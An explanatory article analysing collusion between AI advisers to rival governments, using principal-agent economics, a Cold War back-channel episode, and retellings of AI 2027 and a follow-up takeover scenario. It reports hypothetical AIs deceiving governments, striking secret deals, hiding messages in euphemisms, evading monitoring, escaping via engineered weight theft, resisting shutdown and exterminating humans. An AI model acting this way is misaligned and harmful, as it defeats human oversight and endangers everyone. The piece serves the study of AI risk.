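# Collusion between AI advisers to rival governments in AI takeover scenarios

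## What counts as collusion between AI advisers

Collusion between AI advisers is a hypothetical event in which two AI systems, each working for a different government, secretly cooperate against one or both governments. It appears in several AI takeover scenarios, which describe how AI systems might gain power that humans could not take back. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in 2025. In a typical scenario, two rival states are in an arms race or close to war, and the leaders on each side rely on their own AI for advice. The two AIs then settle the rivalry between themselves on terms that at least one side's leaders never learn about.

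An AI adviser here is a system that a government consults on decisions or lets steer its side of a negotiation. It might summarise intelligence for a president, estimate how the rival would respond to a missile deployment, draft treaty clauses, or exchange drafts directly with the rival's system. It needs no formal authority to do any of this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) mentions US legislation from 2023 that would require human oversight of decisions on nuclear strategy. Such a rule would leave final approval to a human, but a president who gets nearly all the facts and options from one system has less control over the decision than the rule suggests.

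Economists call the parties in such a relation the principal and the agent. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the agent should act. An estate agent, for example, knows the market better than the seller and earns a commission only on a sale, so he may push for a quick sale at a low price, and the seller has trouble telling that advice from good advice. If the buyer also has an agent on commission, both agents want the deal to close, and a private agreement between them could cost either client money. With AI advisers, the principals are two governments and their leaders.

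The estate agent's private interest comes from his commission, whereas an AI adviser's would come from its training. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern system until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals in directly, and behaviour that looks right in training can rest on goals they did not intend. A system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers and principals intended. ("Goal" here means an outcome that the system's behaviour steadily steers towards, and implies nothing about an inner life.) Misalignment is different from error. An adviser that skews its count of the rival's missiles to get a particular decision is misaligned, while one that miscounts them has only made a mistake.

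Those billions of numbers are the model's weights. They are stored as a large computer file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run one copy of the model or thousands at once. A government's "adviser" is therefore likely to be many copies working in parallel. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so a government may keep consulting its model without noticing that its rival now runs the same one.

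### Three conditions

Collusion between AI advisers takes place when all of the following hold:

1. Two AI systems with different principals coordinate.
2. Their coordination works against at least one of those principals.
3. Nobody tells that principal.

Collusion between AI advisers, as meant here, is narrower than collusion in the ordinary sense. Hammond and colleagues describe collusion in general as secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense, and their standard example is firms that push up prices at the expense of consumers. Those firms owe consumers no loyalty, but colluding advisers harm one of their own clients, which makes the offence look more like a breach of trust than a cartel.

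Because the definition requires two systems with different principals, it excludes an AI that deceives its own government alone. It also excludes two copies in one ministry that cover up each other's mistakes, since both serve the same government. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* describes a broader possibility, in which AIs in many roles act together until humans lose control. Collusion between rival governments' advisers is a special case in which the humans on the two sides are trying to keep secrets from each other.

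Coordination between advisers works against a government if it leaves that government worse off, by its own aims, than an honest adviser with the same knowledge and bargaining position would have left it. A concession alone doesn't show this, because every treaty involves concessions. Two systems that privately agree on a file format harm nobody. A harder case is a pair of advisers that secretly slant their reports to prevent a war neither government wants. The outcome suits everyone, but the leaders have lost a decision that belonged to them, and they have only the advisers' word that the slanting stopped there. It seems right to count that loss as a harm, though almost any important secret between the two systems would then count as working against their governments.

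An adviser has told its principal about an arrangement only if someone with the power to stop the arrangement receives the information in a form they can understand. An adviser that puts the crucial clause on page 4,000 of a technical annex has not met this standard. The adviser can keep the arrangement secret from other people and still keep faith with its principal, though this may annoy colleagues. During the first strategic arms talks between Washington and Moscow, around 1970, Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin negotiated without telling the official American delegation, but Kissinger consulted President Nixon as he did so. If a government discovers a hidden arrangement through its own surveillance, its adviser has still colluded.

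### Coordination with and without messages

"Coordinate" is the vaguest word in the definition, and competition lawyers have dealt with it the longest. Lawyers and economists distinguish explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where they do not. Rival managers who meet to fix prices have made an illegal agreement. Two petrol station owners who watch each other's prices and never undercut them may charge drivers just as much, but in general they break no law.

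Software can also collude. After German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors and by 9 percent across markets with more than one, according to research summarised by Hammond and colleagues, who take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. However, the researchers inferred the collusion from the margins. Petrol pricing is also a simple repeated game with quick feedback, while arms negotiations offer far fewer rounds in which two systems could learn each other's habits.

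Explicit and tacit collusion are harder to tell apart in AI systems than in human managers. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems may communicate in forms quite unlike human ones, and that two systems' choices can also align through a common cause, without any communication between them. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a law paper, adds that courts ask what the parties intended, and that it may be impossible to say what an AI system intended in the traditional sense.

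A definition based on messages or intent would be hard to apply. A more workable test is that two advisers coordinate if each acts as it does only because it expects the other to play its part. Exchanging messages is one way to create that expectation. When two systems help each other without having exchanged any message about it, this is called tacit coordination. It counts as collusion if it also harms a principal who does not hear of it.

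AI advisers might also have less need to bargain with each other than the members of a cartel do. Firms that fix prices remain competitors, each tempted to undercut the rest, and much of the economics of cartels is about how they resist that temptation. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems might collude without any such temptation to overcome, because their goals are compatible with each other and differ from those of their principals.

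### Agents who collude against their employer

The classic treatment of collusion against one's own principal is *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), a working paper published in a journal the following year. It adds a supervisor to the standard economic model of a principal and an agent. An owner (the principal) employs a worker (the agent) whose output depends on effort and on whether conditions are easy or hard. The owner sees only the output. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions, which she can suppress but not forge.

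If conditions are easy but the owner does not know it, the worker can slack off, blame hard conditions and collect pay for effort he never made. If this is worth 100 to him, he will pay the supervisor up to 100 to report that she found nothing. The owner can prevent this by setting pay so that the supervisor and worker together do at least as well when she reports proof that conditions are easy as when she hides it. In this simple case, that means rewarding the supervisor with at least 100 for the proof. No bribe then changes hands, but the threat of collusion still costs the owner money and makes supervision less worthwhile. More generally, Tirole argues that such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervisory effort and communication inside an organisation.

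*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended the model to a supervisor who takes money for agreeing beforehand not to look. In the standard type of collusion, the supervisor instead misreports what it has found. Both types are easy to picture in a government that uses one AI to check the work of another. The checker might leave something it saw out of its report, or it might run only tests that it expects the adviser to pass.

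In Tirole's model, everyone works for one owner, while advisers to rival governments do not. The model still carries over because once two advisers have exchanged a disloyal proposal, each holds evidence against the other. The rival's adviser is then in the supervisor's position. It is the one party that could prove your adviser's disloyalty, so its silence is valuable to your adviser. But the rival government, not you, sets that adviser's rewards, and it may not want to help you and may not know there is anything to report.

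### Hard cases

*Both governments order their AIs to bargain with each other, and both can read every word.* This is not collusion, even if the exchange is very fast and the treaty is poor, because governments are free to make bad agreements. But this holds only if the governments can actually understand what passed between the systems. Leaders learn very little from a transcript of several million words that no official has time to read. In experiments, language models have also hidden messages inside innocent-looking text, which officials could miss even if they read all of it.

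Two honest advisers to rival governments can recommend the same treaty without any contact. Economists since John Nash in 1950 have proposed general principles for picking one division of the gains out of the many that two parties could accept, and two competent systems that apply the same principle to the same facts will reach the same division. Each honest adviser also tells its own government what it recommends and why, and the advice serves that government. Matching advice is therefore weak evidence of a pact, and differing advice is weak evidence against one, because colluding systems could easily arrange to differ.

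*Two advisers never communicate, and both urge rearmament because an arms race makes each of them more important.* The test of dependence determines whether this is collusion. If each adviser would urge rearmament whatever the other did, both governments have bad advisers, but the advisers aren't colluding. If each urges it because it expects the other to respond in kind, and would recommend restraint if it expected restraint in return, they are colluding without communicating. The leaders would see much the same thing either way, because each side's build-up is real and makes the other adviser's warnings true. Cutting the communication lines between the advisers would not change their advice.

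*One adviser betrays its government, and the other reports everything to its own.* Whether this counts as collusion depends on how the informed government responds. If it tells its adviser to refuse the offer, there has only been an attempt at collusion, and the government has gained useful intelligence. If it tells its adviser to accept, the two systems are coordinating against a principal that doesn't know about it, and all three conditions hold. This is collusion even though one of the AIs has been loyal to its government, because the definition requires only one victim.

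*An adviser is secretly loyal to the rival's human leaders.* Someone may have tampered with its training, for instance. This is espionage. The adviser serves humans abroad and need not coordinate with any other AI, so it falls outside the definition. The distinction matters because espionage can make one government lose to the other, whereas in the takeover scenarios both may lose to the AIs. If the adviser does work with the rival's own AI on the orders of the rival's leaders, it falls under the previous case.

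*Copies of one model advise both governments.* Two copies that answer to different governments count as two advisers, even if their weights are identical, because the definition counts principals. Shared weights may make coordination easier. Hammond and colleagues describe the reasoning with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player facing a near-duplicate can reason that the other will probably choose as it does, so its own cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate. If each copy helps the other for this reason, their conduct meets the test of dependence even though they have exchanged no messages. A shared flaw alone is not collusion. If the model overrates the advantages of striking first, both governments get the same terrible advice and could go to war, but neither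 copy's advice depends on what it expects of the other.

### The walk in the woods

Human negotiators have gone behind their governments' backs too, and one Cold War episode is close enough to collusion to show which parts of the definition matter most. In 1982 Paul Nitze, a veteran of American defence policy, led the US delegation at talks in Geneva on medium-range missiles in Europe, and Yuli Kvitsinsky led the Soviet one. The Soviet Union had deployed SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe, and NATO planned to answer with American Pershing II ballistic missiles and slower cruise missiles. President Reagan's official position was the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviets dismantled all of their missiles, and the talks made no progress.

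In July, Nitze and Kvitsinsky went for a walk in the hills outside Geneva. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, describes the walk in detail in the chapter *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*. Nitze had brought four papers that he had not cleared with the White House or the State Department. The last set out fifteen elements of a compromise, under which the United States would give up the Pershing II and deploy only cruise missiles, and the Soviets would sharply reduce their SS-20s. Kvitsinsky read the papers and commented on them.

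Two agents with different principals had coordinated, and at least one had exceeded his instructions. A National Security Council official wrote that month that Nitze had gone "far beyond his instructions". Nitze said in his defence that the president had authorised him to "explore with my opposite number any possibility of significant movement".

But Nitze told his principal. He telephoned Eugene Rostow, the head of the US arms control agency, the next day, briefed his delegation the day after that, and went through the papers with the National Security Adviser before the end of the month. In ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), a pair of oral histories from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, Thomas Graham, who served on Nitze's delegation, recalls that Reagan was well disposed to the plan until Richard Perle of the Pentagon came back to town and got his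 superior, the Secretary of Defense, to oppose it. Moscow also refused, probably because it thought it could hold out for no American missiles at all, according to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*. This is how a back channel ordinarily works. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Paul Nitze, 1987*, from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Nitze said, with the earlier strategic arms talks in mind, that someone from each side looks informally for a compromise without giving away his own side's position, and the two sides then decide whether to accept it.

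The people involved never agreed on whether the package worked against the United States. Graham thought the terms very favourable. Peter Swiers, a State Department official whom ADST also interviewed, thought them deficient, because inspectors could not have verified a partial limit on missiles that were so easy to hide, and because the allies had committed themselves to the zero option at American insistence. Later events can support either view. In March 1983 Reagan offered an interim deal short of zero, roughly as Nitze had. In 1987 the two countries signed a treaty that eliminated the whole class of missiles, in line with the zero option. If historians can still argue over whether a deal harmed one side, leaders in a crisis are unlikely to settle that question about an AI's deal. Whether the adviser told them about the deal is a far simpler question and a better basis for a definition.

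Disclosing the talks did not undo all their effects. The same official complained that Nitze might have undercut the zero option just by discussing an alternative, which gave the Soviets a hint of where the Americans could compromise. Moscow also drew on the episode in November 1983, when, as Time's *A Soviet Walkout* recounts, Soviet ambassadors delivered letters in five Western European capitals asserting that Nitze had made a new proposal. Under it, NATO would cancel its entire deployment in exchange for a cut in SS-20s to 120. American officials took this for an attempt to divide the allies and damage Nitze at home. A government told by its rival that its own adviser has been making private offers would struggle to know whether to believe it, because the rival would have reason to say so whether or not it was true.

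Both governments could reject the 1982 compromise because it reached them as a proposal and had no effect until they acted on it. An AI adviser that also writes the intelligence summary, the list of options and the verification clauses would not need to submit such a proposal. It could lead its government to the same outcome one recommendation at a time, with the leaders approving each one.

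## The secret deals in the two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario with two alternative endings, and in each one AI advisers gain this kind of hold over a government and use it to carry out a secret deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and their group, the AI Futures Project, published it in April 2025. Rodriguez and Cox, who presented the group's later work in 2026, say that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance.

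The "race" ending of AI 2027, in which misaligned AIs kill almost everyone, was written first. It came from starting at the present day and repeatedly asking what would happen next, with many drafts thrown away and begun again. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. The "slowdown" ending was then written from the same starting situation to show a more hopeful outcome as well. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention in the notes that it was harder to write, since they had to get from a bad position to a good result. The race ending is therefore closer to a plain forecast, while the slowdown ending is a guess at how humans would most likely stay in control after such a bad start.

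*AI 2027* (2025) says that neither of its endings is a recommendation. The team behind it does not endorse many of the choices in either one, and thinks the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about how well developers could align an AI. The team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, shows what they would like to see instead. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China strike a verified deal, and superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in every field) arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Larsen has also argued for spreading AI development over perhaps a decade rather than a single year. So the team does not object to AI treaties between rival powers, and the treaties in *AI 2027* go wrong because the AIs design them.

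The dates in *AI 2027* are tentative. In November 2025 the authors added a note to its website explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They are even less sure about the parts of the story that depend on what very capable AIs would do, such as the secret deals, and compare predicting these to predicting the chess moves of a much better player.

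### The cast and the vote

AI 2027 avoids singling out real companies by inventing OpenBrain, the leading American AI company, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese one. OpenBrain is ahead, partly because it has more and better chips. In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, one of OpenBrain's models, and DeepCent begins using the model.

By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and runs as hundreds of thousands of copies. Training has left it misaligned, with a jumble of drives that add up roughly to doing more research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. It secretly plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. Staff notice warning signs and write a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the New York Times in October. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company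 leaders and government officials.

The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against the AI is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and investigate in the slowdown ending, so two members' votes decide which ending happens.

The American AI adviser is Agent-5 in the race ending and Safer-4 in the slowdown ending. The Chinese adviser in both endings is DeepCent-2, which is misaligned.

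### The race ending: a pact against both governments

After the vote, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Within months, most senior US officials trust Agent-5 as an adviser, largely because it is so good at the job.

China seeks a deal with the United States before the AIs make one of their own. In November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind, and the General Secretary sees that the United States could soon use AI to bring down his government. Chinese safety researchers have also made him afraid of misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development, and most of the American public favours talks. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that it makes no sense to stop while winning, and he agrees. The two countries do not sign a treaty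 until 2029, and its central clause comes from the AIs.

Early in 2028, DeepCent-2 works out what Agent-5 is doing. It is suspicious of its American rival, and it recognises the behaviour because it would do the same if it had the chance. Nobody else really understands what is going on, and American safety researchers have already predicted so many disasters that people laugh at them. DeepCent-2 could tell Beijing, but instead the two AIs agree to support each other's interests against the humans, even though their goals differ somewhat.

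*AI 2027* covers this agreement in a single sentence. It does not say what each AI promised, how the two communicated, or what kept either from cheating. An appendix describes how superintelligent AIs could bind each other by building a joint successor, but in the race ending that successor does not arrive until 2029, so for about a year nothing in the story holds the two AIs to their deal. At least one published reply, *AI 2027 response*, dismisses the partnership as implausible because Agent-5 is much stronger than the other AI.

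Each AI then alarms its own side. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months it can provide weapons that withstand all of this. The commanders, who had been uneasy about taking humans out of the loop, now speed up Agent-5's spread through the armed forces and the arms industry. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs plan production without the usual red tape, and by the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month.

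The arms race benefits both AI advisers, even though either could turn its weapons on the other. They run the factories and, increasingly, the weapons, so the build-up moves power from both governments to them. Most of the new factory capacity goes into building more factories. The build-up also gives frightened leaders a reason to accept the peace that the AIs will offer them. AI 2027 does not say whether the AIs agreed to issue matching warnings, and each might have issued its warning anyway for its own reasons.

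In 2029 the two governments agree to end their arms buildup. Their AIs propose that both countries replace them with a single new AI, Consensus-1, which the two old AIs will design together. This lets the AIs avoid a fight that neither wanted. The humans believe that Consensus-1 will want both America and China to flourish. International monitors watch as the United States ceremonially moves its chips from Agent-5 to the new model, and China does much the same. The monitors can confirm that the swap has taken place, but they can't check the goals of Consensus-1, which are a blend of its two misaligned designers' goals.

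With no rival left, Consensus-1 waits while medicine cures most diseases, poverty ends, and people trust the AI more with every week that passes without treachery. It also gets permission to build factories in more and more places. By mid-2030 the remaining humans are in its way, so it releases biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed and then triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. Datacentres and laboratories arranged to suit Agent-4 then cover the Earth's surface. DeepCent-2's side also gets a share in this world, but Kokotajlo and colleagues leave out the details because they did not seem important.

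The pact was only partly to blame for this outcome. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future, and the two AIs had not yet agreed on anything by then. By that account, Agent-5 had nearly won in Washington without a partner. The remaining obstacle was another superhuman AI, backed by a nuclear power, that understood exactly what Agent-5 was doing and could have exposed it. Under the pact, that AI helped Agent-5 instead.

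### The slowdown ending: a pact against one government

When the committee votes to slow down, researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. They then build a series of models that reason in readable English, at least at first, and reach Safer-4 by April 2028. In the story, Safer-4 is superintelligent and really is aligned. The researchers cannot be sure of that, because AIs wrote most of the tests and safety argument, and the researchers would not discover a mistake until it was too late.

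OpenBrain loses its lead by starting again. The President makes up for this by shutting down the other big American AI projects and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which then has five times as much as DeepCent. China fears that it will fall hopelessly behind and considers going to war. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned in the way Agent-4 was, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. On the Chinese government's orders, it adopts a quick fix that everyone present believes will work, but it fails.

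The human leaders also have chances to settle. In December 2027, diplomats discuss a pause, a merged research project and an international regulator, but neither government wants to look as if it is giving in. Two months later, Safer-3 presents the President with options that include a compromise giving each side most of what it wants, but he decides to race.

In June 2028 the United States and China hold another summit. Some American delegates get Safer-4's advice through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates have custom laptops connected to DeepCent-2. The delegates observe the formalities while the AIs steer the talks. The Americans warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, but the two sides cannot find a test that both would trust.

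In July, DeepCent-2 makes Safer-4 an offer without Beijing's knowledge. It admits that it is misaligned and does not care about China at all. It wants power, computing resources and certain kinds of information, and would like to spend the rest of time doing research while it spreads through the stars. It asks what Safer-4 will give it.

DeepCent-2 has to be able to deny all this, because Safer-4 might tell the Chinese. AI 2027 suggests that DeepCent-2 could plant euphemisms in some of the text it writes for the public. Safer-4 would understand them, but humans would have to take Safer-4's word for what they meant, and Beijing does not trust Safer-4.

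Safer-4 answers that its own training succeeded, and that it will one day help its American masters fill the universe with their colonies. The two AIs then divide up space, in a process that AI 2027 likens more to a calculation than to ordinary haggling. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger than DeepCent-2 and China, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 has little interest in the Earth, so it will let Safer-4 do nearly anything there. If Safer-4 wants to overthrow the Chinese government and install an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 will go along with it for a few per cent more of space. AI 2027 gives no figures for the basic split, but if it were 80 to 20, Safer-4 might win DeepCent-2's agreement by accepting 77 to 23.

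Neither AI trusts the other, so they need machinery to enforce their bargain and the humans' consent to install it in both countries. They get that consent through what AI 2027 calls a decoy treaty, whose public text gives the United States and China practically everything they want. To enforce the treaty, the AIs will jointly design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, and new chips that can run nothing else. The same machinery will also enforce the secret agreement. The deception could work even if the treaty contained no false clause, because officials might correctly confirm that every provision does what it is supposed to do without learning that the machinery has a second purpose.

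DeepCent-2 then tells Beijing only the cover story, a peace treaty that both sides can accept, while Safer-4 gives the White House an accurate account of the whole discussion. AI 2027 doesn't mention any prior permission to bargain, so Safer-4 seems to have acted much as Paul Nitze did on his walk in the woods. Both governments rejected Nitze's deal, but here both accept the treaty, and only the White House knows what else the treaty will do.

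American leaders benefit from the treaty long before anyone divides up space. The Vice President is running for president and is trailing badly in March. By September, with a peace agreement to show voters, he leads by five points, and he wins in November. Nothing in the story suggests that voters or Congress hear about the secret agreement.

Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress them. A bloodless coup, aided by drones, is followed by elections. The AIs on both sides had been planning this for years, and Chinese leaders realise that DeepCent-2 has betrayed them only when it is too late to respond. Other countries join a world government that is named the United Nations but plainly controlled by the United States.

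It is unclear how many Americans share in this victory, because by this point the Oversight Committee, a group of at most twenty or so executives and officials, controls the AIs. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee hands that control back to democratic institutions or keeps it for good. Rodriguez and Cox are more pessimistic and describe the scenario's alternative to extinction as an irreversible concentration of power.

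### The two deals compared

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI is misaligned | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | DeepCent-2 |
| Who makes contact | DeepCent-2 sees through Agent-5; the authors do not say who approaches whom | DeepCent-2 makes a deniable offer to Safer-4 |
| What the AIs trade | Support against the humans, and later a share for each in the goals of Consensus-1 | Most of space for Safer-4 and the rest for DeepCent-2, which gives up China's government for a few per cent more |
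| What Washington is told | A peace treaty, with a joint successor that will serve both countries | The whole discussion |
| What Beijing is told | The same as Washington | A peace treaty that both sides can accept |
| Who loses | Both governments, and nearly everyone else | The Chinese government |

The same five people wrote both endings from the same premises, so the presence of a secret deal in both adds little evidence that one would occur in reality. It does show that they think aligning the American AI would not be enough to prevent one. A single misaligned adviser can start the collusion if the other side is willing to make a deal.

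In the race ending, the two AIs deceive and harm both of their principals. In the slowdown ending, their deal meets the definition of collusion only with respect to the Chinese government, which never learns that DeepCent-2 is working against it. The American government hears about the deal from an adviser it sees as loyal, and the President decides to exploit DeepCent-2's betrayal. The American government could refuse to sign the treaty, and it gains from the deal.

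Chinese leaders see nearly the same events in both endings: an arms race, a peace treaty on surprisingly good terms, then a joint successor AI and an orderly replacement of the old AIs under inspection. They would have no way to tell from these events whether a coup or extinction would come next.

The US government learns more in the slowdown ending, but only from Safer-4. If Agent-5 in the race ending had told the President in confidence that DeepCent-2 was selling out China and that the treaty was a trick at Beijing's expense, it would have been lying, but its report would have been much the same as the one the President receives in the slowdown ending. Two misaligned advisers could even tell both governments this story at once, with the names reversed, and each government would sign the treaty believing it was cheating the other.

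## Other scenarios of this kind and the assumptions they share

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) also features a secret deal, this time with three AIs and more than a dozen governments. Its author, who signs his commentary as Steven, wrote it in early 2026 in MATS, a programme that trains people in AI safety research. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped him choose the events and broadly agree that they are at least plausible.

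Steven made two main changes to AI 2027. In his version, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when humans try to shut it down. He also made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and the AIs more persuasive. He kept the 2027 dates to avoid changing too much at once, but he thinks much the same could happen in 2030 or 2035.

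### Agent-4 escapes to China

Early in 2027, China steals Agent-2 from OpenBrain, as it does in AI 2027. DeepCent adapts the stolen model and calls the result Deep-1, so the leading Chinese AI is derived from an American one. A few months later, NeuroMorph's AI removes a safety check from a hospital network's medication software, and four intensive-care patients die. The deaths turn an already angry public further against AI and make Washington more willing to intervene. Meanwhile, Elaris builds Elara-3, which is aligned.

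Agent-4 appears at OpenBrain in September. It is misaligned, expects that the staff may find out, and prepares to escape. It could copy its own weights to outside computers, but it would then have little computing power, no alibi if caught and no powerful allies. Instead, it uses its large role in OpenBrain's cybersecurity to let the next Chinese theft of weights succeed and to cover the tracks. Even the hackers do not know they had inside help.

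At DeepCent, Deep-1 already handles security, writes the training code and chooses the experiments. The staff give it Agent-4's stolen weights and tell it to learn what it can, with some caution in case the Americans have set a trap. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and is wary of both Agent-4 and its own developers. It runs a few copies of Agent-4, evades DeepCent's monitoring system and talks to them. The two AIs agree to cooperate and become so involved in DeepCent's work that neither can seize power alone.

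The two AIs inside DeepCent serve the same company, so their pact becomes collusion between advisers to rival governments only in November, when other governments start to take Agent-4's advice.

In October a whistleblower exposes the concerns about Agent-4. The President has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, and he orders Agent-4 shut down when officials conclude that it is more likely than not misaligned. Chinese researchers ask Deep-1 to help them interpret the published results, and it steers them towards the view that Washington condemned Agent-4 for refusing to serve American ambitions. DeepCent still freezes its copies of Agent-4, partly because Deep-1, now renamed Deep-2, is nearly as capable. Before the freeze, Agent-4 smuggles its weights out to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud companies around the world.

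### A dozen governments take it in

On 5 November Agent-4 leaks its weights onto public websites and underground forums, so that any government with enough computing power can run it. It then writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance, and that the Americans will soon build an AI that makes every other country a client state. It admits that they have reason not to trust it completely, but promises that they will be able to watch everything it does and switch it off if it ever acts against the national interest. It also tells leaders who might be tempted that it could be useful to them personally.

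The United States responds by threatening countries that harbour Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of their diplomats. Countries that refuse Agent-4 can share 15 per cent of America's AI computing power and use a strong version of Elara-3, provided they let American inspectors search their large datacentres for Agent-4. Close allies also get limited votes on the committee that oversees American AI. Many governments accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, decide that the deal would still leave them dependent on Washington and begin using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks.

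Agent-4 secretly helps hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs. Some of the governments then use it for policing and cyberdefence, and crime falls sharply. As relations with the United States worsen, many of them put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles. If a government does not, Agent-4 hacks its military software. Deep-2 gains control of much of China's military technology in the same period. Neither AI manages to break into any country's nuclear command system.

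Agent-4 and Deep-2 secretly keep in touch throughout. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. But their chances will get worse if they wait, because the United States has now given most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, where more than 300,000 automated researchers are improving Elara-3.

### Three AIs divide up space

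On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American AI progress could justify a nuclear response. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 recommends a deal, pointing out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of the threats and do not fear retaliation as humans do. The United States limits its retaliation to destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure.

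This restraint spoils the other two AIs' plan for a wider war. They contact Elara-3 directly, with no humans monitoring, and tell it that they have conventional and biological weapons and will use them if necessary. They say they would rather settle, and since they care little for the Earth, they offer to leave it to Elara-3 in return for a share of the rest of the universe. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of space and Agent-4 25 per cent, while Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies.

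In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the loyal American AI gets most of space because it is on the stronger side. In this scenario, the loyal American AI, Elara-3, is also on the stronger side but gets a quarter. According to Steven, this is because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the humans it represents, prefers a small, certain share to a gamble on everything. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese Communist Party.

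The rest of the arrangement closely follows AI 2027. It includes a public treaty, this time on AI arms control, and a jointly designed Consensus-1 that will also enforce the division of space. Making enough chips that run only Consensus-1 will take nearly a year. Until then, the treaty's signatories must shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between many of the remaining chips.

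Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, which decides the deal is the only way forward. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their governments about the arms-control treaty but not the division of space. By the definition used here, they are colluding against China and every government that took Agent-4 in. Elara-3 stays loyal to its own government, although it negotiated before reporting to it.

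The treaty takes effect at the start of 2028 and throws the economy into disarray. People fear a collapse, and some discuss pulling out. The AIs then advise every country to stay in, and they help limit the damage. A sceptical official in Delhi who asked what the Americans' AI was recommending would hear that it agreed with Agent-4. That would sound like independent confirmation from a rival, but the two systems had a deal that depended on the treaty's survival.

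By the end of 2028 Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. In the following decades the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes fall, realising too late that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have betrayed them, and a world government led by the United States takes over. Humans spread through their quarter of space and permanently lose the other three quarters. Steven thinks the deal could equally have collapsed into a world war, and he does not claim that the outcome he describes is the most likely. He wrote the version where the deal holds largely because it was easier to work out.

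### How its author and readers judge it

Kokotajlo comments that several months of geopolitical upheaval followed by a grand treaty seem a bit too fast and optimistic. He suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that there might have been a third world war. He still takes the pattern seriously because "things like this happen quite often" in the group's tabletop exercises. By this he means the upheaval and the treaty, and he does not mention how often players in those exercises make secret deals on behalf of AIs.

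He also admits a flaw in AI 2027's slowdown ending, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" once humans decide to shut it down. Until he read Steven's draft, he had not thought carefully about what two misaligned AIs would do if a country stole one and gave it to the other to study.

Steven was surprised that his story ended so much like AI 2027 after diverging so far in the middle. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty that served many nations, but both ran into problems. He does not know whether the similarity reflects something real or his own lack of imagination, which is hard to rule out because he took Consensus-1 from AI 2027.

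A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog found two weak points in the deal. The first is that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to prove to Elara-3 that their weapons exist while hiding from everyone else that they are making them. This seems difficult, although they need less proof because Elara-3 already suspects much of what they tell it. The reader also asked why other countries would sign, since they don't know the secret terms and should wonder why the United States is giving up its lead. Steven partly answers this in his own commentary, saying that leaders think the treaty is much narrower than it is, that the AIs can easily trick them, and that they have few alternatives to war. A government in that position might well sign a treaty it found suspicious.

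### Forerunners in fiction

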